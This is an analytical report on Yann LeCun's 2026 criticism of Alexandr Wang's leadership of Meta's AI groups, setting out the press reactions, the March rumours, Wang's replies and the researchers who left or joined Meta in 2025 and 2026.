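FAIR's purpose was changing by then. After Zhao's appointment in July 2025, LeCun wrote that his job had always been long-term research and "building the next AI paradigms", and that "my role and FAIR's mission are unchanged", according to Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*. In a later memo, Wang made FAIR one of four teams, alongside TBD Lab, a product research unit and an infrastructure team. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* describes FAIR's task in that plan as developing ideas that Meta could later use to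 train larger models. LeCun wanted instead to find a replacement for those models.

LeCun gave a similar account later in 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab to bridge FAIR and the Llama organisation, and that FAIR was pulled into the new lab's short-term objectives. There was also talk of restricting publications. He insisted he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and with Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth.

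The head of a division can greatly affect a researcher's work without giving that researcher instructions. Wang explained the October job cuts to staff, and FAIR lost some of its senior people in those cuts. LeCun's denial that Wang directed him can be true even if Wang's decisions shaped what he could do.

LeCun said he was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would like him to stop telling the world that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He said he would not change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong". As the "perhaps" shows, he was guessing about Wang. In the quoted remarks, he does not suggest that Wang wanted anything else from him or say that Wang ever asked him to keep quiet.

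LeCun's complaint seems to be mainly one of principle, with some resentment about his lost rank. The principle is less absolute than he made it sound, because Zuckerberg had told him what to do before. By Landymore's account, Zuckerberg ordered LeCun to develop an LLM after ChatGPT appeared, and LeCun agreed on condition that it would be open and free. At VivaTech he recalled weekly debates among Meta's leaders over whether to release Llama 2 openly. He and Bosworth argued hard for it until Zuckerberg gave in. In those years LeCun could argue with the person who made the decision, and sometimes he won. By late 2025 he was chief scientist of one team out of four, and the division's head was relying on the technology LeCun had dismissed. He probably missed influence over the company's direction more than freedom from instructions.

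The principle also suits FAIR better than TBD Lab. LeCun makes an exception for work that is mostly engineering, and training a large model is closer to that. The researchers also share one expensive pool of computing power, so someone has to decide which experiments get it.

### "Completely LLM-pilled"

LeCun described the researchers Meta had hired for its superintelligence work as "completely LLM-pilled". He explained at VivaTech that the phrase describes people who believe making LLMs bigger leads to superintelligence: "They took the pill, and now they're hypnotized." He had not coined it for Wang's recruits. *EP20* of the Information Bottleneck podcast, from December 2025, has a chapter on Silicon Valley's "LLM-pilled" monoculture.

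The phrase is a roughly fair description of the recruits, since Zuckerberg had hired them to build LLMs. As a criticism, it depends on the "dead end" argument and has little to do with Wang's inexperience. Several of the recruits had the research careers that Wang lacked, and LeCun still thought they were wrong. He was more cautious about the enormous pay offers, saying only that "the future will say whether that was a good idea or not".

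Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) presents the disagreement about AI's future as central to LeCun's outburst. It argues that the disagreement hardly matters to Meta, because every large technology company now needs good LLMs, whether or not they lead to superintelligence. This is a good defense of Meta, since a company can't wait a decade for world models while its rivals sell chatbots. But Semafor also claims that almost nobody believes bigger computing clusters will produce superintelligence, while LeCun thinks Meta hired a lab full of people who do. Both probably exaggerate. Some of the recruits had made their names in reinforcement learning for reasoning, which takes more than building a bigger model.

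### Two readings of the forecast

LeCun predicted that "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave", in addition to the many who already had. In The Decoder's report, the prediction comes directly after his account of Zuckerberg sidelining the GenAI organisation over Llama 4. Slashdot's summary, from the day of publication, follows the same order and does not mention Wang.

The headlines linked LeCun's forecast of staff departures to Wang. CNBC's *AI godfather says Meta's new 29-year-old AI boss is 'inexperienced'* (2026) put "inexperienced" and a warning of "staff exodus" in the same headline. Small's article goes further in the line under its headline, where LeCun warns that Wang "will trigger staff exodus". The article itself contains no such warning and, like The Decoder, places the forecast after the sidelining of GenAI.

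If the forecast was about Llama 4, most of the people who leave should come from the old GenAI organisation. They had lost Zuckerberg's confidence before Wang arrived, and many would have left whoever took over. Departures should be concentrated in the year or so after the reorganisation and then decline, as fewer people who worked on the failed model remain. TBD Lab should be largely unaffected, since its recruits arrived afterwards and Meta gave them the most important work.

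If Wang is the cause, departures should spread well beyond GenAI to researchers at FAIR and some of the people Meta hired for TBD Lab, because they work most closely with him. The departures should continue for as long as he is in charge. The reasons people give for leaving should include problems that a head with research experience might have handled better, such as publishing, the choice of projects or the way Meta treats scientists.

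The remark's placement and wording both favour the Llama reading, since "a lot of people have left" follows naturally from a story about a group that fell out of favour. The Wang reading is an inference, but a reasonable one. In the same interview LeCun said that Wang did not know what repels researchers, and a manager who lacks that knowledge will probably drive some away. The two causes are also hard to separate, because Zuckerberg hired Wang in response to the same failure that made GenAI fall out of favour. An engineer who left in the autumn of 2025 after losing an important project to TBD Lab would fit both readings.

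eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* (2026) shows how easily they run together. It places the forecast after the Llama 4 story but illustrates the losses with people who had left Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, two of whom went back to OpenAI. Recruits who change their minds within months are poor evidence about a demoralised Llama team. They are better evidence for the Wang reading, although they may simply have preferred their old jobs.

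The forecast is very hard to get wrong under either reading, because LeCun gave no number, date or group. A lab that keeps 80 per cent of its staff each year loses 36 per cent in two years and almost half in three, which most people would call a lot. Departures would be evidence about Wang only if the rate were unusually high compared with rival labs, or if the people leaving were the ones the Wang reading refers to. LeCun also had an interest in the forecast, because he was starting a company that would want to hire some of the same researchers.

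### Does a lab's head need to have done research?

LeCun did not explain why Wang's lack of research experience matters, but he fairly clearly meant that running a lab well requires knowing what researchers want, and that people learn this by doing research. Wang has done almost none, so by this argument he is likely to run the lab badly.

The head of a lab should know what researchers want, since good ones can easily find another job, but researchers don't all want the same thing. LeCun values the freedom to publish and to choose his own problems. Many of TBD Lab's recruits came from companies that keep their best methods secret, so they had already accepted jobs without much of that freedom. They may have cared more about computing power, strong colleagues and money. According to Fortune, Wang said on the programme TBPN that the lab he had built in his first 60 days had 100 people and was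 "smaller and more talent dense than any of the other labs". That is some evidence that he knew what would attract this sort of researcher, although Zuckerberg was recruiting too and the pay offers were enormous. Whether the recruits stay is a better test of how well Wang understands them.

The weakest step in LeCun's argument is the claim that people have to do research to learn what researchers want. Some heads of AI labs do fit his description. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, led research at OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021 with colleagues who also left OpenAI.

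Sam Altman, whom they left behind, is a counterexample. Altman dropped out of university, founded a start-up and ran an investment firm, and OpenAI produced ChatGPT under his leadership. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped to remove him. Many of the employees also had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares at a high price. Still, so much support would be surprising if a leader without a research career necessarily repelled researchers.

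Robert Taylor, who had trained as a psychologist, ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where researchers built one of the first personal computers, the Alto. When Taylor fell out with Xerox's management and left in 1983, many of the lab's best people followed. He had never made a career of computing research, but he had spent years funding it at the Pentagon, which meant visiting the leading groups and judging what they needed. Wang also got to know the leading labs from outside, by selling them data, but a supplier probably learns less about why a lab's researchers stay than about what the lab buys.

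Having a distinguished scientist at the top doesn't guarantee that people will stay, either. Most of the researchers who wrote the first Llama paper left while LeCun was chief scientist and Joelle Pineau ran FAIR.

A handful of famous labs can't settle the matter, because they also differ in money, timing and luck. More systematic evidence from other fields supports LeCun on the whole. Goodall (2009), in *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities*, found that a university's research improves on average some years after it appoints an accomplished scholar as its head. *Socrates in the Boardroom* (Goodall, 2009) describes interviews with 26 university heads, which suggested one explanation, that scholars better understand the university's core business. Another possible explanation is that a university determined to improve its research both appoints a scholar and spends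 more on research. The delay also matters, because Wang had been at Meta for about half a year when LeCun judged him.

Evidence about bosses in general is closer to LeCun's point. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, found that a boss's technical competence was the strongest single predictor of a worker's job satisfaction. They also followed the same workers over time. In its simplest form the method assumes that

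W<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + βC<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

where W<sub>it</sub> is the well-being of worker *i* in year *t*, C<sub>it</sub> is the competence of that worker's boss, α<sub>i</sub> is everything about the worker that stays the same, and ε<sub>it</sub> is everything else. Subtracting each worker's own average over the years removes α<sub>i</sub>. A positive β therefore can't arise just because cheerful people think well of both their jobs and their bosses. It could still arise if a worker who has a bad year thinks less of both.

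Bayes Business School's *Job satisfaction affected by boss competency* measured competence by whether the boss could do the employee's job if necessary, whether the boss had risen through the company, and how competent the employee thought the boss was. Wang would do badly on the first two measures, because he could not have done LeCun's job or Zhao's and he came from outside the company. LeCun gave his own opinion of Wang to the Financial Times. But the study's findings are averages over ordinary workplaces and mostly concern immediate supervisors. A FAIR researcher whose supervisor was another scientist may have had little to do with Wang.

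Meta's best reply is that Wang doesn't need to supply the scientific judgement, because Zhao does. Zuckerberg announced that Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction for our new lab" and work directly with him and Wang. LeCun's own praise of Wang supports this reply, since a boss who "knows what he doesn't know" can leave scientific decisions to a scientist.

LeCun has also divided the work at AMI Labs, which had raised $1 billion by March 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026). He is executive chair and leaves LeBrun to run the company. LeCun told the Financial Times that he "can't be a CEO" because he is "too disorganised for this, and also too old". He sees himself as good at inspiring people and guessing which technology will work. So he evidently doesn't think the best scientist should run the organisation.

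But the parallel with Meta is imperfect. LeBrun had at least worked in a research lab, FAIR, after Facebook bought one of his earlier start-ups. LeCun also chairs the board that LeBrun answers to at AMI Labs, whereas Zhao reports to Wang at Meta. Wang could therefore overrule Zhao on which experiments should get scarce computing time, unless Zhao persuaded Zuckerberg to step in. Zhao was also responsible for the new lab, not FAIR. Rob Fergus still directed FAIR, but it had lost LeCun, the scientist with the most influence in a dispute with Wang.

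## Reactions and Wang's reply, January to June 2026

The first reports of LeCun's interview emphasized different remarks. On 2 January, Business Insider's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* led with that description and LeCun's prediction that more people would leave. Benzinga paired the same two remarks. On 6 January, CNBC emphasized a "staff exodus", a phrase LeCun never uses in the interview. Slashdot and Fast Company's *Yann LeCun* led with the Llama 4 benchmarks. The Decoder emphasized his refusal to be told what to do, while Landymore presented the interview as an account of LeCun's worsening relationship with Zuckerberg.

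The benchmarks were probably the best choice, because anyone could look up Wang's career, but it was new for Meta's own chief scientist to concede that the team had fudged results. Fast Company went a little beyond what LeCun said when it reported that he described different versions of Maverick and Scout. In the full interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä quotes him directly only on the results being "fudged a little bit". She paraphrases his statement that the team used different models for different benchmarks, without naming Maverick or Scout. Fast Company also wrote that Ahmad Al-Dahle had denied testing one version and releasing another, but the charge he rejected in April 2025 was training on the test questions.

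Heikkilä met LeCun for lunch in Paris before Christmas, so LeCun was still working at Meta when he criticised his manager. In the article, Wang first appears in the paragraph after the forecast of departures, which fits the Llama reading. But Heikkilä had to arrange material from a three-and-a-half-hour lunch into an article, so the order mainly shows how Heikkilä understood the remark.

The full text also shows that LeCun used the phrase "completely LLM-pilled" while saying that it had become politically difficult to stay at Meta. He said Zuckerberg liked his research on world models, but the people hired for the superintelligence work believed in LLMs. By this account, LeCun's trouble was with the new hires as a group, which "perhaps" included Wang.

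Meta did not immediately respond to Benzinga's request for comment. Semafor defended the company on 7 January, arguing that Meta must get good at scaling LLMs, whatever they lead to. It dismissed the "superintelligence" in the name of Wang's division as marketing. This argument addresses LeCun's complaint about the technology better than his complaint about Wang, because if the job is to scale LLMs, it is fair to ask whether someone who has never done it should be in charge.

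In a concession to LeCun, Semafor also suggested that the AI boom might slow breakthroughs compared with the previous decade, when companies gave brilliant academics immense resources and let them publish immediately. FAIR was one of the labs that worked that way.

### LeCun's other interviews in January

Later in January LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he could do management but didn't like it. "I kind of hated being a director," he said of his time running FAIR. Business Insider reported the conversation in *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager* and mentioned his earlier comments about Wang.

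LeCun's admission that he was "not good at this career management thing" does not make his criticism of Wang's qualifications hypocritical, because he had claimed to know what researchers want, not to be good at running a lab. His case does count against the stronger claim that research experience makes someone suited to directing a lab, since he had extensive experience and, by his own account, was not suited to the job.

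In the same interview, LeCun disagreed with the decision to let FAIR's robotics team go. Robots are one of the main uses he sees for world models, so the decision hurt the research he cared about most. He blamed Zuckerberg for it and didn't mention Wang when discussing it. According to Heikkilä, LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 on three conditions: he could keep his job at New York University, he would not have to move to California, and the new lab would make its results public. Zuckerberg agreed to these conditions when Wang was still a teenager. The publishing review of autumn 2025 strained the third condition.

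By 26 January, when The New York Times published its interview with him, LeCun was warning the whole industry. NYU's summary of the interview mentions neither Wang nor Meta.

### AMI Labs and LeCun's interest

LeCun was raising money for AMI Labs when he spoke to Heikkilä, and said the early news of his departure had "pushed us to accelerate the calendar". He called the "neolab", a start-up that does fundamental research, the most fertile place for new ideas. His examples were Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. He said he hoped Murati's investors knew what they were doing, and that he knew Sutskever's had no idea.

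LeCun was asking investors to make a similar bet on him. Two weeks before the interview appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that AMI Labs was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. On 10 March the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The new investors therefore got about 23 per cent (1.03 / 4.53) of a company less than three months old. They included the chip designer Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. A start-up's first sizeable round is usually called a seed round, but Handelsblatt's *The entire industry is digging the same trench* reported that those involved called this one a "coconut" round.

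AMI kept close ties to Meta. LeBrun had worked under LeCun at FAIR. According to TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*, the board of LeBrun's company, Nabla, freed him by agreeing that he would become its chairman and chief AI scientist, and Nabla got "privileged access" to AMI's world models in return. TechCrunch also mentions reports that Laurent Solly, who had stepped down as Meta's vice president for Europe in December, would join AMI. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that Meta could well be AMI's first client. But WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* described the company as a bet against labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

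LeCun's own interests hardly affect his remark about Wang's inexperience, because anyone can check it against Wang's career. His claim that LLMs are a dead end is the premise of AMI Labs, and a founder who has raised a billion dollars on it won't give it up easily. But LeCun had argued for it in public for years before he had a company to promote, so the belief seems to have led to the company. His admission about the benchmarks suited him by distancing him from a failed model, but it also embarrassed a company that he hoped to have as a partner and customer, so he had little reason to make it up.

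LeCun's interest weakens the forecast of departures much more. A statement is stronger evidence the more likely the speaker is to make it if it's true than if it's false. Suppose, for illustration, that a founder who wants to hire Meta's researchers would predict departures 90 per cent of the time if many were about to leave and 80 per cent of the time if they weren't. Someone who began at 50 per cent should then move only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. LeCun had inside knowledge, so the real figure may be higher, but the forecast still needs support from what Meta's staff actually did.

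LeCun knew a great deal about what repels researchers, but it also helped him recruit if researchers at Meta thought their boss didn't understand them. There is no sign that the interview helped him with investors, since AMI's valuation was about the same when the funding round closed as before the interview appeared.

LeCun apparently thinks a lab that can't keep its researchers is failing, whoever runs it. In June he applied the same standard to Elon Musk's xAI, calling it "kind of a failure, frankly" because its founding team had left, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026).

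### The March rumours

In early March 2026 a rumour spread that Zuckerberg had lost patience with Wang. It grew out of Meta's creation of an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice president at Reality Labs, Meta's headset division. The group was separate from Wang's team and reported to Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg just posted a totally normal and fine photo*, which cites The Wall Street Journal's original report.

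The Times of India's *Mark Zuckerberg is ‘done with’ the Meta’s highest-paid employee* went much further, concluding that the whole experiment with Wang had already failed. It based this on its claim that Zuckerberg was "routing engineering talent, data pipelines, and model evaluations around him entirely" and quietly building a backup plan. But a company can add an engineering group alongside a research lab without taking the lab away from its head. The article was also careless with basic facts, giving Zuckerberg a "$29 billion stake" in Scale AI when that was roughly the value of the entire company.

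The story was popular on Reddit, and IDN Financials also reported it. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* repeated the claim that Wang's researchers now reported to other executives. On 9 March Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called the story "totally false". According to Gairola (2026), in *Meta Shuts Down Rumors Mark Zuckerberg Sidelined Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang*, Stone wrote that Wang had helped create the new team, still ran MSL and TBD Lab, and had "growing not waning influence". By the next day The Times of India had changed its headline. Zuckerberg posted a photograph of himself with Wang.

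Stone's denial is convincing on Wang's formal position, since Meta was still describing him as the leader of MSL in June. But a spokesperson would say "growing not waning" in almost any circumstances, so the phrase is weak evidence, and the photograph is even weaker. Zuckerberg did give the new group to Bosworth instead of Wang. He may have wanted Wang to concentrate on models, or he may not have wanted one executive to control everything, and the reorganisation alone can't show which.

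According to Gairola, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Wang had told colleagues he felt "suffocated" by Zuckerberg's oversight. If that is right, LeCun and Wang had much the same complaint about their superiors within weeks of each other. Wang would also be less responsible for what happened in his division, because a chief executive who watches one executive that closely probably makes many of the decisions himself.

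### Wang on the Core Memory podcast

Meta released Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Wang, in April 2026. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the model was also a test of Zuckerberg's enormous spending on AI. On 13 May, Wang appeared in Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), an episode of more than 80 minutes with the journalist Ashlee Vance. Vance wrote that Wang had "basically been in hiding" since joining Meta.

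Wang declined to criticize LeCun in return. In Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill*, he said that they had seen each other in India a few weeks after the interview and that LeCun had congratulated MSL on Muse Spark. These must have been separate occasions, because Muse Spark did not come out until April, and a photograph in Murphy's *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge* shows Wang on 19 February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where LeCun also spoke. LeCun did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, so both accounts come only from Wang.

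"Yann is a notable, very outspoken person," Wang said. "I think everyone always knows what Yann is thinking." (At least one reposted copy of the Business Insider article wrongly credits these words to LeCun.) Wang called hostility between AI leaders "unfortunate" and hoped it would fade as people realised how important the technology was. He said published accounts of these leaders were never entirely correct, and that he preferred to put his frustration into his work.

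This was a sensible way to reply. Wang had no research career to point to, so he would have done badly in an argument about his experience. A well-received model would help him more than anything he could say. But LeCun's congratulations weren't a retraction. He had already said that Wang "learns fast", and he has never denied that LLMs are useful. He could admire Muse Spark as a product and still think its makers were wrong about superintelligence and that Wang didn't understand researchers.

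Wang came closest to answering LeCun on what attracts researchers when he discussed pay. *Alexandr Wang's First Meta Interview*, a machine-written summary of the episode, reports that he rejected the idea that Meta's recruits came only for the money, saying that most already had very good financial prospects where they were. The argument has some merit, since people who will be rich anyway are freer to care about computing power, colleagues and the chance to start again.

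But the argument is weaker than Wang needs it to be. A researcher with $20 million of shares at OpenAI may still find $100 million from Meta hard to refuse. If pay was the main attraction, Wang's success in recruiting is better evidence of Zuckerberg's budget than of Wang's understanding of what scientists want. Vance also asked Sam Altman, Wang's former roommate, about him, and said on the podcast that Altman "did not have flattering things to say". Altman had warned in June 2025 that Meta's offers would not create a great culture. He was losing staff to Meta at the time, so his opinion should be treated with at least as much caution as LeCun's.

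### What Meta's staff said about Wang

In early June Hannah Murphy spoke to current and former employees and to associates of Wang for the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*. The article is the fullest outside account of his first year, and its sources disagree about him. Critics called his leadership frenetic and said he had overstated incremental progress. Some current and former employees doubted that Meta could take a leading position under him. One former employee said that Wang, Zuckerberg and the TBD Lab staff had "set a pretty low bar for Muse Spark internally and externally" while other labs moved fast.

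Russ Salakhutdinov, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University and formerly Meta's vice-president of AI research, took Wang's side and, unlike most of the critics, gave his name. He was very impressed by how much TBD Lab had done in a short time, and added, "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen." LeCun, who disagrees with Salakhutdinov about how well Wang is doing, praised Wang in almost the same words for knowing what he doesn't know. Salakhutdinov's point about listening matters more, because knowing what you don't know only helps if you then listen to the people who do.

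Meta gave the newspaper a fuller defence than it had offered in January. The company said "Alex's record speaks for itself" and credited him with helping to build one of the industry's strongest research teams in less than a year.

Inside TBD Lab, Wang seems to have given researchers much of what LeCun says they want. He tried to create a start-up culture with little hierarchy and held regular happy hours with bubble tea. In discussions among Meta's leaders, he put improving the models ahead of releasing products quickly, which is closer to a researcher's priorities than LeCun's description of him would suggest.

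Employees outside TBD Lab did not share these advantages. The lab works in a secure area of Meta's headquarters that requires special badges, and other employees have occasionally been caught trying to sneak in. Zuckerberg and Wang both have offices there. Several people told the Financial Times that Wang had also argued for more emphasis on proprietary models over Meta's long-standing practice of releasing its models openly. A researcher who cared about openness as much as LeCun did would have found Wang's lab unattractive, however friendly it was to its members.

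In keeping with Wang's 2025 memo to Zuckerberg, TBD Lab tried to develop an entirely new codebase for training models, but several people said the effort ran into difficulties. People familiar with the project said Muse Spark ended up using some of the code and datasets associated with Llama 4. An experienced head of research might have foreseen how hard it is to replace a working system, although experienced engineers often underestimate the difficulty too.

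Wang then publicly suggested that Meta had developed Muse Spark "from scratch", which irritated people who thought he was ignoring the Llama team's contribution. Of everything in the article, this fits LeCun's criticism best. Researchers build their careers on credit for their work, and someone who had spent years among them would probably have been more careful about giving it. But Meta's older AI teams, whose work was at issue, already had reasons to resent TBD Lab.

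The unnamed sources' claims are hard to assess because the newspaper does not say how many people it interviewed or how many of the critics had worked directly with Wang. One of Wang's associates described the year as a rough start in which he had to "find his power at the company", but thought he had "found his groove" by June.

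## Who left and who joined Meta's AI groups, 2025 to December 2026

Many people have left Meta's AI groups since January 2026, as LeCun predicted. They include several of the most expensive recruits of 2025, and in May Meta laid off about a tenth of its whole staff. These departures alone don't show that Wang drove anyone away, because people were leaving the groups years before he arrived and leading researchers change employers throughout the industry. Meta has also continued to hire leading researchers.

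### Departures before the interview

Most of the team behind the first Llama model had left before Wang arrived. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people who wrote the original Llama paper had left Meta, some as early as January 2023 and a few in 2025. They had spent more than five years there on average. Goldman (2024), in *The ‘Meta AI mafia’ brain drain continues*, reported at least three more senior departures in April 2024, after Meta had lost several experienced AI staff to start-ups within weeks. Joelle Pineau left FAIR in May 2025, shortly before the Scale AI deal. None of these people can have left because of Wang, and it would have been safe to predict more departures at any time since 2023.

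Others left within weeks of Zuckerberg announcing Meta Superintelligence Labs. National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* names Bert Maher, who had spent twelve years at Meta and helped build PyTorch, a software library many AI researchers use to build models. Maher joined Anthropic. Tony Liu, a long-serving manager, also left. They left too soon for Wang's management to have had much effect. The reorganisation or newcomers' much higher pay may have put them off, or they may simply have had good offers.

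Some of the newcomers left quickly. Ethan Knight resigned from TBD Lab after less than a month and went back to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Two other AI researchers, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, left around the same time, but Meta said that neither had ever started work in TBD Lab. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) calls this distinction "PR hair-splitting". The distinction may serve Meta's public relations, but it matters here because people who never worked in Wang's lab have no first-hand experience of working there.

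Agarwal had joined Meta from Google DeepMind in April 2025, before Meta hired Wang. In the farewell that Futurism quotes, he wrote that after seven and a half years at Google and Meta he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". Meta's explanation, that some people decide to stay in their current job during an intense recruiting process, doesn't fit Agarwal because he already worked at Meta.

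Of the researchers who nearly left, Shengjia Zhao was the most important. He threatened to quit, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder, but stayed on as chief scientist. Wang's lab could have lost its leading researcher in its first months, well before anyone could judge how Wang ran it. Like Zhao, most of the recruits in Zuckerberg's June memo had come from OpenAI and could easily return there.

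In the GenAI organisation, people lost their positions before they left Meta. The Financial Times' *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* reported in August 2025 that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the Llama work, was not head of any team in the new structure. Chris Cox no longer oversaw generative AI, because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. In January 2026 Airbnb announced that it had hired Al-Dahle as its chief technology officer. His departure is the clearest case for the Llama reading of LeCun's forecast, in which people leave because they lost Zuckerberg's confidence over Llama 4. Al-Dahle's model disappointed, Zuckerberg gave his work to someone else, and he left, as he probably would have under any new boss.

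FAIR lost people in a different way, through the October 2025 job cuts. The cuts are weak evidence of whether Wang repels researchers, because Meta had decided it could do without those people. When LeCun said that Wang didn't know what researchers find repulsive, he was warning about the people Meta wanted to keep. Wang does share responsibility for the cuts, since he defended them to staff.

### Resignations in 2026

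Some of FAIR's researchers followed LeCun to AMI Labs. Quentin Garrido, who led the V-JEPA physics study at Meta, was working there by October 2026. Researchers who share LeCun's belief in world models had an obvious reason to join him whoever ran Meta's AI division, so their moves are poor evidence about Wang. LeCun also helped to fulfil his own forecast when they followed him.

Ruoming Pang led the team that built Apple's AI models until July 2025, when Meta hired him with a package worth tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Fortune (2025). He ran the infrastructure that Meta Superintelligence Labs used to develop its models. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* reported that he left for OpenAI in February 2026, after about seven months. His exit was unrelated to world models.

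Wallstreetcn's *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026) values Pang's package at more than $200 million, tied to specific targets, and places his departure in a wave of resignations from Meta's AI team. Since he left so early, he presumably gave up most of that money. Either OpenAI offered him enough to make up for it or he disliked something at Meta, and the move alone can't show which. It does weaken the idea, encouraged by Sam Altman and others, that Meta's recruits were there only for the pay. If that were true of Pang, he would have had every reason to stay until he had collected the money.

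A compute lead from OpenAI, who helped manage the computing power that AI models need, joined Meta in April 2026 and was back at OpenAI in June. Two months is hardly long enough to learn how a laboratory is run. Emily Dalton Smith also left in June, two months after taking charge of the AI overhaul of Meta's internal tools, according to Clubic's *Des nouvelles de chez Meta* (2026). Those tools are software for Meta's own employees, so her exit had more to do with the company's wider troubles that spring than with research.

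Jiahui Yu left in August 2026 after 14 months. He had come from OpenAI and was one of the eleven recruits named in the June 2025 memo, the group whose departures would count most against Wang. Yet he thanked Wang when he left. He may have done so out of politeness and kept any complaints to himself, but he could have left Wang out, as LeCun did in his own farewell.

Andrew Tulloch's exit attracted the most attention. He had worked at Meta for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded Thinking Machines with Mira Murati. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports that Meta tried to buy that company, failed, and approached Tulloch instead. The press put Meta's offer at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "ridiculous".

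Headlines such as Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* suggest that Meta paid Andrew Tulloch this sum. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, relays a more careful account from The Wall Street Journal: the $1.5 billion figure depended on the highest bonuses and a strong share price, and Tulloch turned the offer down. He joined some months later, in October 2025, on undisclosed terms.

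On 9 September 2026, the day after Meta launched its Muse assistant and a new set of models, Tulloch told colleagues that he was leaving. He did not give a reason or say where he was going. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had been putting off his departure until the launch. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, but neither Meta nor Anthropic had confirmed this when The Next Web published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

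Of all the departures, Tulloch's is probably the best evidence that researchers leave because of how Wang runs the division. He worked in TBD Lab, had no part in the failure of Llama 4, and knew what Meta was like after 11 years there. He changed his mind within a year, and Wang's leadership may be the reason. But he had also stayed only about a year at Thinking Machines. And if he had found Wang intolerable, he would have been less likely to wait for Wang's big launch, unless a bonus depended on it.

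The last prominent departure announced in 2026 was outside the research groups. 财经网's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026) reported that Santosh Janardhan, head of infrastructure and co-head of engineering, said on 11 November that he would leave in early 2027. He joined Facebook in 2009 and played a key part in building its software, hardware, networks and data centres. His departure matters a great deal to Meta's ability to train large models, though leaving after so long at the company needs no special explanation.

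### The staff changes of May 2026

Meta's largest upheaval of the year affected engineers across the company. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta laid off 10 per cent of its staff while revenue and profits were at record highs. It also moved about 20 to 30 per cent of its software engineers to labelling data for AI models, with almost no notice. Many engineers then began looking for other jobs, including some who had kept their roles.

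The layoffs came on 20 May. One AI infrastructure engineer had started interviewing a few weeks earlier, guessing that the chance of losing the job was 50 per cent. The engineer kept the job, got a supportive new manager, and turned down offers from Google and a start-up. A month later the start-up raised its offer and the engineer left, expecting another round of layoffs in 2027. In Britain, where Meta had to warn people before dismissing them, it withdrew many of the warnings after a few weeks, but by then the people who had received them were already looking for other jobs.

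Meta had not usually made counter-offers, but it began making them. Gergely spoke to seven senior engineers who had resigned and found that Meta was offering people at their level extra shares worth $400,000 to more than $1 million, paid out over three years. The largest counter-offers went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. Three engineers with Anthropic offers received one of these counter-offers. Two refused, and the third accepted but left for Anthropic a month later.

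These interviews are good evidence of why people left, because several interviewees described similar low morale, constant reorganisation and fear of the next layoffs. They can't show how many left, since Gergely mostly talked to people who had resigned or were thinking about it. They also don't separate the AI groups from the rest of the company.

Gergely attributes the reassignments only to someone "from above", and a decision that affected so many of the company's engineers must have had Zuckerberg's approval. Scale AI's business was labelling data, which might suggest that Wang was behind them. His division stood to benefit if Gergely is right that the purpose was to restart Meta's work on AI models that write code.

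The engineers' complaint is close to LeCun's. Gergely describes Meta as treating engineers like interchangeable parts and taking away their autonomy, without asking them or their managers what they wanted. LeCun said that you don't tell a researcher what to do, and experienced engineers also seem to dislike this. A head of AI who better understood what talented people resent might have argued against the plan. Wang may have done so, but people outside Meta don't know.

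### Recruits in 2025 and 2026

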